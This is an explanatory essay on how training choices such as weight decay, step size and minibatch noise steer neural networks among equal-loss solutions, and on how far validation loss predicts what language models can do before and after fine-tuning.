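Tiberiu Musat's *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) supports the earlier explanation when training uses weight decay. It proves that when the learning rate is very small and the decay is very weak, a network that has fitted its data moves along the zero-loss solutions towards smaller parameters.

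In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to a network's architecture could change the procedure it learns for modular addition. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that these procedures are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If they are right, the training set-up determines the details but not the general method, at least for this task.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that weight decay can also affect how language models perform after fine-tuning, even when their pre-training loss is similar.

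### Steps of finite size

Without any weight decay, the length of the steps still influences the result. If the steps were infinitely small, the parameters would follow a smooth path of steepest descent. Real steps are jumps, and they leave that path because the gradient changes along the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that the jumps stay closer to the smooth path for a different function:

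L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The extra term is the sum of the squared gradient entries multiplied by a quarter of the learning rate.

We can find the quarter with a short calculation. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes its curvature. Over a time η, the smooth path on L moves the parameters by approximately

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L

while a jump moves them by −η∇L. We want to add a penalty c‖∇L‖² that cancels the unwanted second term. The gradient of this penalty is 2cH∇L, so it adds −2cηH∇L to the movement. The two terms cancel when c = η/4.

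For example, if L = θ² and the learning rate is 0.1, a jump multiplies θ by 0.8. The smooth path on L would multiply it by 0.819, and the smooth path on the modified loss by 0.803.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not change which parameters have the lowest loss, but it can change which of them training reaches. Barrett and Dherin show this with the model a × b × x. When x and the correct output are both 1, every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, training ends at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49 with tiny steps, and at about a = 1.83 and b = 0.55 with a learning rate of 0.4. Both endpoints compute the same function, but in a larger network a different path can lead to a model that behaves differently.

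Barrett and Dherin also trained image classifiers and found that higher learning rates led to flatter regions of the loss and better test accuracy. To check that the gradient penalty could cause such an improvement, they added it to the loss explicitly, and test accuracy improved again. Their theory covers full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses the whole training set, and holds only for moderate learning rates.

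### The edge of stability

Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate η is too high for the curvature of the loss. On a quadratic loss λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is more than 2, this factor is below −1, so θ changes sign at every step and grows without bound. The largest stable curvature is therefore 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9 and the oscillation dies out, while at 210 it is −1.1 and the oscillation grows.

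The loss has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the network's sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that sharpness tends to rise during training, which makes it hard to choose a learning rate η low enough to keep 2/η well above it. When they trained a network on 5,000 small photographs with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200, which is 2/η. The parameters began to oscillate, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

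But training did not collapse. The sharpness stayed at 200 or slightly above it, and the loss kept falling overall, despite many short rises. During another run, Cohen and colleagues raised the limit from 200 to 300 by cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again towards 300, so the learning rate had evidently been limiting it.

A simple valley shows how the oscillation can limit itself. Let x be the position across the valley and y the position along it, and let the loss be λ(y)x²/2, where λ(y) is the curvature across the valley. The loss is zero everywhere on the valley floor, where x is zero. The gradient along the valley is λ′(y)x²/2, so when the parameters oscillate across the valley, gradient descent also moves y in the direction that lowers λ. A wider oscillation pushes y harder towards a flatter part of the valley. When λ drops below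 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the push fades.

In 2022, Alex Damian and colleagues developed this idea into a general theory of "self-stabilisation", in which gradient descent approximately lowers the loss subject to the constraint that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function and proved that training on it ends with a sharpness just below this limit.

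This limit rules out some solutions, however low their loss. For the model a × b × x, the sharpness at a solution is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent cannot normally settle at (10, 0.1), even though the loss there is zero.

The clearest evidence comes from full-batch training, which developers of large models almost never use. With minibatches, the sharpness does not level off at one predictable value, although step size and batch size still strongly affect it.

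### Noise along the valley floor

Minibatch noise can also move a model between solutions of equal loss. A language model's gradients keep fluctuating even when its predictions are perfectly calibrated, as in the coin-toss example. In the valley, these fluctuations jostle x, which creates the same push towards flatter regions as the oscillation does.

Liu and colleagues calculated the strength of the push for models that have reached the lowest possible loss. At such a point, the variance of the gradient on a single example equals the curvature λ. The jostling then settles at a level that no longer depends on λ, because steeper walls bring stronger noise as well as a stronger pull back to the floor. For small steps and one example per batch, the variance of x is about η/2. Substituting this for x² in the push and multiplying by the learning rate gives an average movement along the valley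 of

−(η²/4)λ′(y) per step

Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten makes this movement a hundred times slower, and so does a hundredfold increase in batch size. In a network with many parameters, the sum of the curvatures in all directions takes the place of λ.

Liu and colleagues' measurements fitted this theory. On a third grammatical task, the model from ordinary training had a total curvature of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarially trained model had a curvature of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2% at the same loss.

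However, flatness is an unreliable sign of a good model. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, yet one is about fifty times as sharp as the other. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found that the same measure of curvature failed to predict how well models of molecules would do on new tasks. Noise may well push training towards flat regions, but whether those regions contain better models depends on the architecture and the task.

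*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a method that has no minibatch noise and uses curvature to choose its steps. When run long enough, the second method reached lower training losses than stochastic gradient descent ever did, but those solutions did worse on test data.

### Drift and mutation in populations

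Evolving populations also move between types of equal fitness. Suppose each of N asexual organisms has a probability u of producing a new mutation with no effect on fitness. Nu such mutations arise in each generation, and each has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over the population. Neutral mutations therefore replace the existing type at a rate of u per generation, whatever the population's size. Motoo Kimura made this neutral drift central to the study of molecular evolution in the late 1960s.

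Mutation can give this drift a direction. If A mutates to B twice as often as B mutates to A, and both are equally fit, a population will be type B about two-thirds of the time in the long run. Weight decay has a similar effect on parameters that do not affect the loss, since it always moves them towards zero. But it acts regularly and on every parameter at once, while mutations are random.

The closest parallel to flat minima appears when mutations are frequent. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues let self-copying computer programs compete. The programs that copied themselves faster won at low mutation rates, but at high rates some slower programs won because mutations damaged them less. They called this "survival of the flattest". Francisco Codoñer and colleagues reported a similar reversal in 2006 for two viroids, tiny infectious strands of RNA, competing in chrysanthemums.

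A calculation shows how this can happen. Let a fast type leave 2 copies per generation and a slow type 1.6. Suppose every mutation kills the fast type, but only 40% of mutations kill the slow type and the rest do nothing. With an average of U mutations per copy, the growth factors are

fast: 2e^(−U)

slow: 1.6e^(−0.4U)

At U = 0.1 these are 1.81 and 1.54, so the fast type outgrows the slow one. At U = 1 they are 0.74 and 1.07, so the fast type dies out while the slow one still grows.

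The slow type wins because it leaves more surviving descendants, so the types are not equally fit. Robustness can also spread among types with the same fitness, as Erik van Nimwegen and colleagues showed in 1999, but only when a population is large enough, or mutates often enough, to contain many variants at once. Otherwise the population drifts without favouring robust types. Minibatch noise, by contrast, pushes a single model towards flatness.

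Kucharavy and colleagues use the parallel to suggest that a flat minimum has more to do with redundancy, in which several parts of a network recognise the same feature, than with an ability to generalise. This would explain why models at flat minima tolerate damage to their parameters even when they do no better than other models on new data.

### Can one effective loss absorb all these forces?

A natural objection is that weight decay, step size and noise are all part of the training procedure, so we could include them in the loss. This "effective loss" would rank solutions that have the same L, giving training a stable target. Biologists do something similar when they multiply 1.6 by e^(−0.4U) and treat the product as the slow type's fitness.

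This works best for weight decay. With plain gradient descent and constant γ, L + (γ/2)‖θ‖² is a stationary objective. It also helps explain grokking, because the sum of squared parameters was falling while the training loss was flat. The match is only approximate here, since Nanda and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales the loss gradient but not the decay.

The correction for step size is less stable because it contains the learning rate. If an engineer lowers η from 0.4 to 0.04 during training, the factor in front of ‖∇L‖² falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the same parameters get a different effective loss. With minibatches, the correction at each step also depends on the batch for that step, according to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023). *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) averages over the random order of batches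 in a full pass through the data, which gives a single function again.

Sometimes no effective loss exists. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) states that one exists only if the corrected push on the parameters is itself the gradient of some function. A push that always moves two parameters around a circle fails this condition, because no function can decrease all the way around the circle and return to its starting value. Chen and colleagues' update generally has a small part that is not a gradient. For Adam, *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives a correction that can penalise large gradients or hinder their reduction, depending on the optimiser's settings and the stage of training.

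The oscillations at the edge of stability do not fit either, because a smooth downhill path in one dimension never overshoots the bottom. Damian and colleagues describe training as lowering L while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η, which is more useful for these oscillations. This problem stays fixed as long as the learning rate is constant, although the description covers only the average movement.

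Even a fixed effective loss may not determine which solution training reaches. The effective loss L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² has the same global minima as L, so the starting point still matters. Weight decay leaves the two-weight model with a single best solution, but a large network can have many minima, and training may stop at any of several.

The objection therefore succeeds when we can write down the effective loss before training, it depends only on the parameters, and the engineer keeps the settings in it constant. If we adjust it afterwards to match wherever training ended up, it predicts nothing, because it could be made to fit any outcome. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, propose treating the optimiser as a design choice, like the architecture, and selecting it for the kind of solution it tends to find. Engineers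 must then know which kind they want and test for it separately, because two models with the same L can be different kinds of solution.

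## What a loss value tells us about what was learned

A loss value does not single out one solution, but it is still informative. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model that reaches 2.5 nats on ordinary text must have learned a great deal. A further drop from 2.50 to 2.49 is much harder to interpret. The model may have acquired a new skill or become very slightly better at thousands of unimportant predictions. Some of the remaining 2.49 nats may also be impossible for any model to eliminate.

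### Loss as code length

A good compression program can use a model to store an outcome in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that outcome. "Paris" takes three bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/8, and one bit if the model gave it 1/2. The total loss on a text is therefore roughly the size of the compressed file, measured in nats instead of bits (one bit is 0.693 nats), and better predictions make the file smaller.

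Suppose that in some context, token k comes next with a true frequency of q_k, and the model gives it a probability of p_k. Adding and subtracting Σ q_k ln q_k splits the expected loss, or cross-entropy, into two parts:

−Σ q_k ln p_k = −Σ q_k ln q_k + Σ q_k ln(q_k/p_k)

Expected loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the data, which is the loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities q. The second is the model's excess code length, the additional length from using the model's probabilities p instead of q. This excess is never negative, and it is zero only if p matches q. If a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 for a fair coin, its expected loss is 0.780 nats, of which 0.693 is the coin's entropy and 0.087 is the excess.

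Training can reduce only the excess, because only the excess depends on p. A loss of 0.780 nats is therefore close to perfect on coin tosses. The same loss would be poor on text in which the context always determines the next token, because all 0.780 nats would be excess.

Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, but researchers can estimate a floor by training models of many sizes and extending the trend. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, used a standard formula for a model with N parameters that trains once on D tokens:

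L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Their fitted formula puts the floor E at 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.6. For a model with 600 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.48, of which 1.35 is the floor, 0.67 comes from the model's limited size, and 0.46 from the limited amount of text. The excess over the floor is about 1.1, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5 because the floor is uncertain. Treating E as the entropy of the text also assumes that an infinitely large model of this kind, trained on unlimited text, would predict as well as possible.

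Comparing two models on the same text avoids this problem, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one loss from the other. It does not cancel if we test the models on different texts. If one model has a lower loss on computer code than another has on poetry, the first may be no better, since code may be more predictable than poetry.

### What averaging hides

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, such as converting dates between calendars, and that learning it raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.74. The loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002. If the model's other predictions also got worse by an average of 0.0003 nats, the average loss would rise even though the model had learned the skill. A validation set of a million tokens would contain only about 100 that test the skill.

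An average can also make a large change in ability look small. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it gets 50 tokens in a row right. If each correct token has a probability of 0.98, the model succeeds 36% of the time. At 0.99, it succeeds 61% of the time, but the average loss per token is only 0.01 nats lower.

Engineers can partly get around this by measuring the loss separately on text that requires the skill they care about, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, but they have to know which skill to look for.

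### Training loss and validation loss

When every batch of training text is new, the training loss is a good estimate of the validation loss at the same point in training, provided the training and validation text come from the same distribution and neither duplicates earlier training text. The program calculates the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the parameters, so the model has had no chance to memorise the examples.

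This is true only of the loss recorded during training. If an engineer measures the loss on the training text again after training, it can be lower than the validation loss, because the model has now trained on that text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* measured this gap in models with a billion parameters and found that it shrank steadily as weight decay increased.

Training loss also stops being a fair test of what a model has learned when training repeats the same data. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens for 100 passes. The validation loss fell to a low of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose as the model memorised the text.

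In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks memorised the random label of every training picture. They did no better than chance on new pictures, because the random labels had no pattern that could carry over.

Random labels from ten categories have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.303 nats, and no model can achieve a lower average loss on new pictures. A network can still bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the training labels, which are fixed once drawn. If that network then gave one category a probability of 0.99 for each new picture and divided the rest equally among the others, its expected loss on random labels would be 6.1 nats, much worse than the 2.303 nats from giving every category equal probability. A training loss below the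 entropy of the data is therefore a sign of memorisation.

### How well loss predicts ability

Qin and colleagues tested whether validation loss also predicts what a model can do. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some once on fresh text, some repeatedly on the same text, and others on a mixture of the original text and paraphrases written by another model. When they plotted average accuracy on five language tests against validation loss, the points from all these models fell on one curve, so knowing how a model had reached its loss added little to the prediction.

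In a second comparison, they measured how well the models predicted correct answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and again found a single curve. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that measure is itself a loss, so the comparison is between one loss and another. The models were too small to solve many of the problems, so the researchers could not usefully compare their accuracy.

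Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is enough to predict a model's abilities, whatever the training settings. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because it consists of average scores over several tests for small models trained on text from a single corpus. A model could have the average score its loss predicts and still be better at one skill and worse at another than other models with the same loss.

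In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume a similar rule in their experiments. They cite Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on the same data to the same pre-training loss have the same abilities, even if their size, architecture and training settings differ. Lourie and colleagues also report an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably as models grow, so the rule does not imply a simple relationship between loss and ability.

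Liu and colleagues found that flatter solutions did better in their experiments on artificial text, so flatness seemed a promising addition to the loss. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on fine-tuned language models. Among models with the same validation loss, flatness did not reliably predict which would do better, and sometimes the flatter model did worse.

Chen and colleagues compared eight versions of their small model, trained on the same text in different ways. They replaced some input tokens with random ones to add noise, reversed half of the texts, or sometimes trained the model to predict a token up to five places ahead ("offset"). They then gave all eight the same tests of ordinary next-token prediction and common sense.

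| Changes to training | Validation loss | Mean accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, reversal and offset | 3.792 | 42.9% |
| Reversal and offset | 3.824 | 42.1% |
| Noise | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Offset | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| Noise and reversal | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| Noise and offset | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| Reversal | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| None | 4.000 | 41.0% |

All seven altered versions had lower loss and higher accuracy than the ordinary one, which supports loss as a general guide. But the most accurate version had only the fourth-lowest loss, and the version with reversal alone tied for third in accuracy despite having the second-highest loss. The rank correlation between low loss and high accuracy is about 0.6.

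Both the agreement and the disagreement are based on very noisy scores. One of the five tests, COPA, has only 100 questions, so ten lucky guesses raise the mean by two percentage points, which is almost the entire range of means in the table. Without COPA, the version with noise and offset falls below the ordinary one. On several of the other tests, the models were barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues sensibly treat the accuracies as supporting evidence rather than a precise ranking.

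### When the loss rises and the answers improve

A model's answers may still be improving when its validation loss rises after many repetitions of the training data. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a billion-parameter model on 1.5 billion tokens, repeated 64 times. The validation loss eventually rose while accuracy on multiple-choice tests continued to improve.

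This can happen because a multiple-choice test depends on the difference between two losses. The program calculates the model's loss on each possible answer and picks the answer with the lowest. Suppose there are two answers:

| | Loss on the right answer | Loss on the wrong answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 3.0 | 2.9 | Wrong |
| Later in training | 3.5 | 4.2 | Right |

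The model now chooses the right answer, although it is worse as measured by its loss on that answer, which has risen by 0.5 nats. It chooses correctly because its loss on the wrong answer has risen more, by 1.3 nats. The model has moved probability from both answers to other possible continuations, which the test doesn't count.

Ni and colleagues found this pattern when they tracked the losses on right and wrong answers during training. Both rose once the model began to overfit, but the gap between them kept growing. The researchers suggest that repetition had made the model overconfident, so its occasional mistakes produced very high losses.

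Overconfidence in a single case can raise the average loss even when a model gets much better at most of its predictions. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in nine cases and 0.1 in the tenth case, for an average loss of 0.85 nats. If it later gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in the nine cases and 0.0001 in the tenth, the average loss rises to 1.02 nats.

A rising loss means that the model's probabilities have become less trustworthy on average, though its ability may not have declined. This matters to anyone who uses those probabilities, for instance to decide when a person should check an answer. Ni and colleagues report that accuracy eventually falls too, usually long after the loss has begun to rise.

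### Loss before and after fine-tuning

Developers rarely release a model straight after pre-training, so they also want to know how well it will respond to further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compared models that differed only in the strength of weight decay during pre-training. Three OLMo-2 models, each with a billion parameters and trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, had validation losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the two with the higher losses did noticeably better than the one with the lowest.

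The largest difference, 0.098 nats, means that the model with the lowest loss gave the correct token a probability about 10% higher (geometric mean over all tokens). This advantage did not carry over to the fine-tuned models.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other models and found that the best setting for pre-training loss was often too low for performance on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning:

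| Model | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with lowest pre-training loss | Weight decay with best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

One possible reason is that weight decay leads to better-organised internal representations. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the hidden states to recognise a text's topic or mood, the classifiers were usually more accurate for models with stronger weight decay. Still, models with lower pre-training loss tended to do better after fine-tuning overall, and no group contained more than ten models. The study shows that choosing by loss can lead to the wrong model among close competitors, but loss may still help distinguish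 good models from bad ones.

Longer pre-training can cause a similar reversal. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of an earlier one-billion-parameter OLMo model, taken from different points in its pre-training, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pre-training were always better. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as a version trained on 1.5 trillion.

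The researchers tuned the learning rate for each version, so a poorly chosen rate does not explain the drop. But all the versions came from one pre-training run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove this difference, they pre-trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions.

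Longer training can lower a model's loss but make the model so sensitive to noise in its parameters that its loss is higher once noise is added. Near a minimum, adding independent noise with variance s² to every parameter raises the loss by about s²/2 times the total curvature. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.70 and a total curvature of 10, and that longer training would lower the loss to 2.65 but raise the curvature to 30. With noise added, the longer-trained model would have the higher loss if s² were above about 0.005.

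| Noise variance | Loss after shorter training | Loss after longer training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | 2.65 |
| 0.002 | 2.71 | 2.68 |
| 0.01 | 2.75 | 2.80 |

The longer-trained model performs better when the noise is small and worse when it is large. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the noise with fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Gentle fine-tuning avoids much of the damage but limits how much the model can learn from the new data.

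They did not find the problem in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may not develop the problem, or they may only develop it later. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' experiments favour the second explanation, because larger models also lost their ability to learn new languages, but did so later than small ones.

Later studies found similar declines in models trained on data other than ordinary language. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trained models on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Between the 29th and 49th passes through the data, one model's pre-training loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average score after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model lost about two points in the same way and did worse on 16 of 23 tasks.

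Sagawa and Kojima pre-trained models of molecules and found that results after fine-tuning levelled off early, while the pre-training loss kept falling. When they froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on its hidden states, longer pre-training was associated with worse results on 26 of 36 tasks.

The model seems to have become better at filling in missing symbols in a molecule's formula and, in doing so, to have lost information that is useful for predicting the molecule's properties. Memorisation of repeated data is not a good explanation for the decline in performance, because performance peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data. Nor had the model become worse at predicting the molecules in the test tasks, since its loss on them also kept falling.

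### Learning that the loss does not show

Conversely, a model can make progress while its loss barely changes. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues studied parity problems like Michaud and colleagues', where a few of many random bits determine the answer. They showed that the network makes gradual progress during the long plateau in loss, although the sudden drop that follows makes it look as if the network found the solution by luck.

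A tiny version of the problem shows where the signal comes from. Suppose there are five inputs, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. Neither of these inputs predicts the answer alone. Now take a unit that adds up all five inputs with equal weights, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training rewards agreement between this output and the answer, the push on a weight is

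average of (answer × input), counting zero whenever the unit's output is zero

Over the 32 possible combinations of inputs, the push is 0.1875 for each of the first two weights and −0.0625 for each of the other three. Training therefore strengthens the connections to the inputs that matter and weakens the rest.

The signal is much fainter in a larger problem. With 101 inputs, four of which matter, the push on each relevant weight is only about 0.0004 in size. That is still about 30 times the push on each irrelevant weight, so the difference can build up over many steps. Barak and colleagues found that networks reached the solution through this kind of gradual amplification rather than blind search. The loss dropped only once the relevant weights were strong enough to affect the output.

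During the plateau in grokking, a circuit similarly develops before performance on new examples improves. The gap He and colleagues found between a language model's hidden states and its output can also be large. After 512 training steps of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between the singular and plural verb was still at chance.

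Much of the high loss early in training came from the last layer developing slowly. When He and colleagues passed hidden states from step 256 of a smaller Pythia model through its last layer from step 1,000, the loss on Wikipedia text fell by 1.50 nats. With hidden states from step 512, it fell by only 0.15 nats.

Differences in loss early in training can mislead engineers who compare training methods after a short trial. In small test runs, He and colleagues varied the last layer's learning rate. After 270 million tokens, the model with four times the ordinary rate had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the model with the ordinary rate. By the end of training, at 10 billion tokens, the losses of all the models were within 0.06 nats of each other.

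The evidence from such classifiers is limited. A classifier may find information that the rest of the network does not use, and choosing between two verb forms is far simpler than writing a correct paragraph. The gap also closed early in training, so it does not affect a finished model's loss in the same way.

### What the studies held fixed

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the models differed in different respects from study to study. Loss predicts ability best when the models trained on the same data and are tested without further training. Qin and colleagues' experiments met both conditions, and the rule that Lourie and colleagues adopt covers the same case.

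If two models were trained on different data, a lower validation loss may only mean that one model's training text was more like the validation text. Ni and colleagues trained models on text of low, medium and high quality and measured their loss on text from another collection. The medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss, but benchmark results improved with quality. Comparisons between different loss formulas are even less reliable. The diffusion models that Ni and colleagues studied fill in hidden words in any order, and their training objective is an upper bound on the usual loss, so a diffusion model can have a higher value than an ordinary model without making worse predictions. In reinforcement learning, the policy loss may show no progress at all.

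Even with the same data, the training recipe affects how well a model's loss reflects its answers. Like Ni and colleagues, Qin and colleagues repeated some of their data up to 64 times, yet they found a single curve. This is probably because they chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, which discourages overconfidence. Ni and colleagues used one standard recipe and let the model overfit, so its loss became a worse guide to its answers.

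A high loss may also reflect poor tuning instead of a bad design. When Lourie and colleagues tried random settings for models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million parameters. A comparison of two small architectures can therefore favour the worse one if an engineer has tuned it more carefully.

Further training makes the biggest difference. Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training improved their models by every measure before fine-tuning, and the harm appeared only after fine-tuning. This is consistent with the rule that equal loss means equal ability, because that rule covers only what a model can do now. How a model responds to fine-tuning also depends on how sensitive its parameters are and how it organises information internally, and the pre-training loss measures neither.

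Sagawa and Kojima's results show why the way a model reached a low loss also matters. When they lowered the loss by using larger models, results on most tasks improved, both with fine-tuning and with frozen models. When they lowered it by training one model for longer, results with the frozen model usually got worse. An engineer choosing a version to fine-tune should therefore fine-tune several candidates and compare the results, as *LaBraM at Scale* recommends, even if one has a clearly lower loss.
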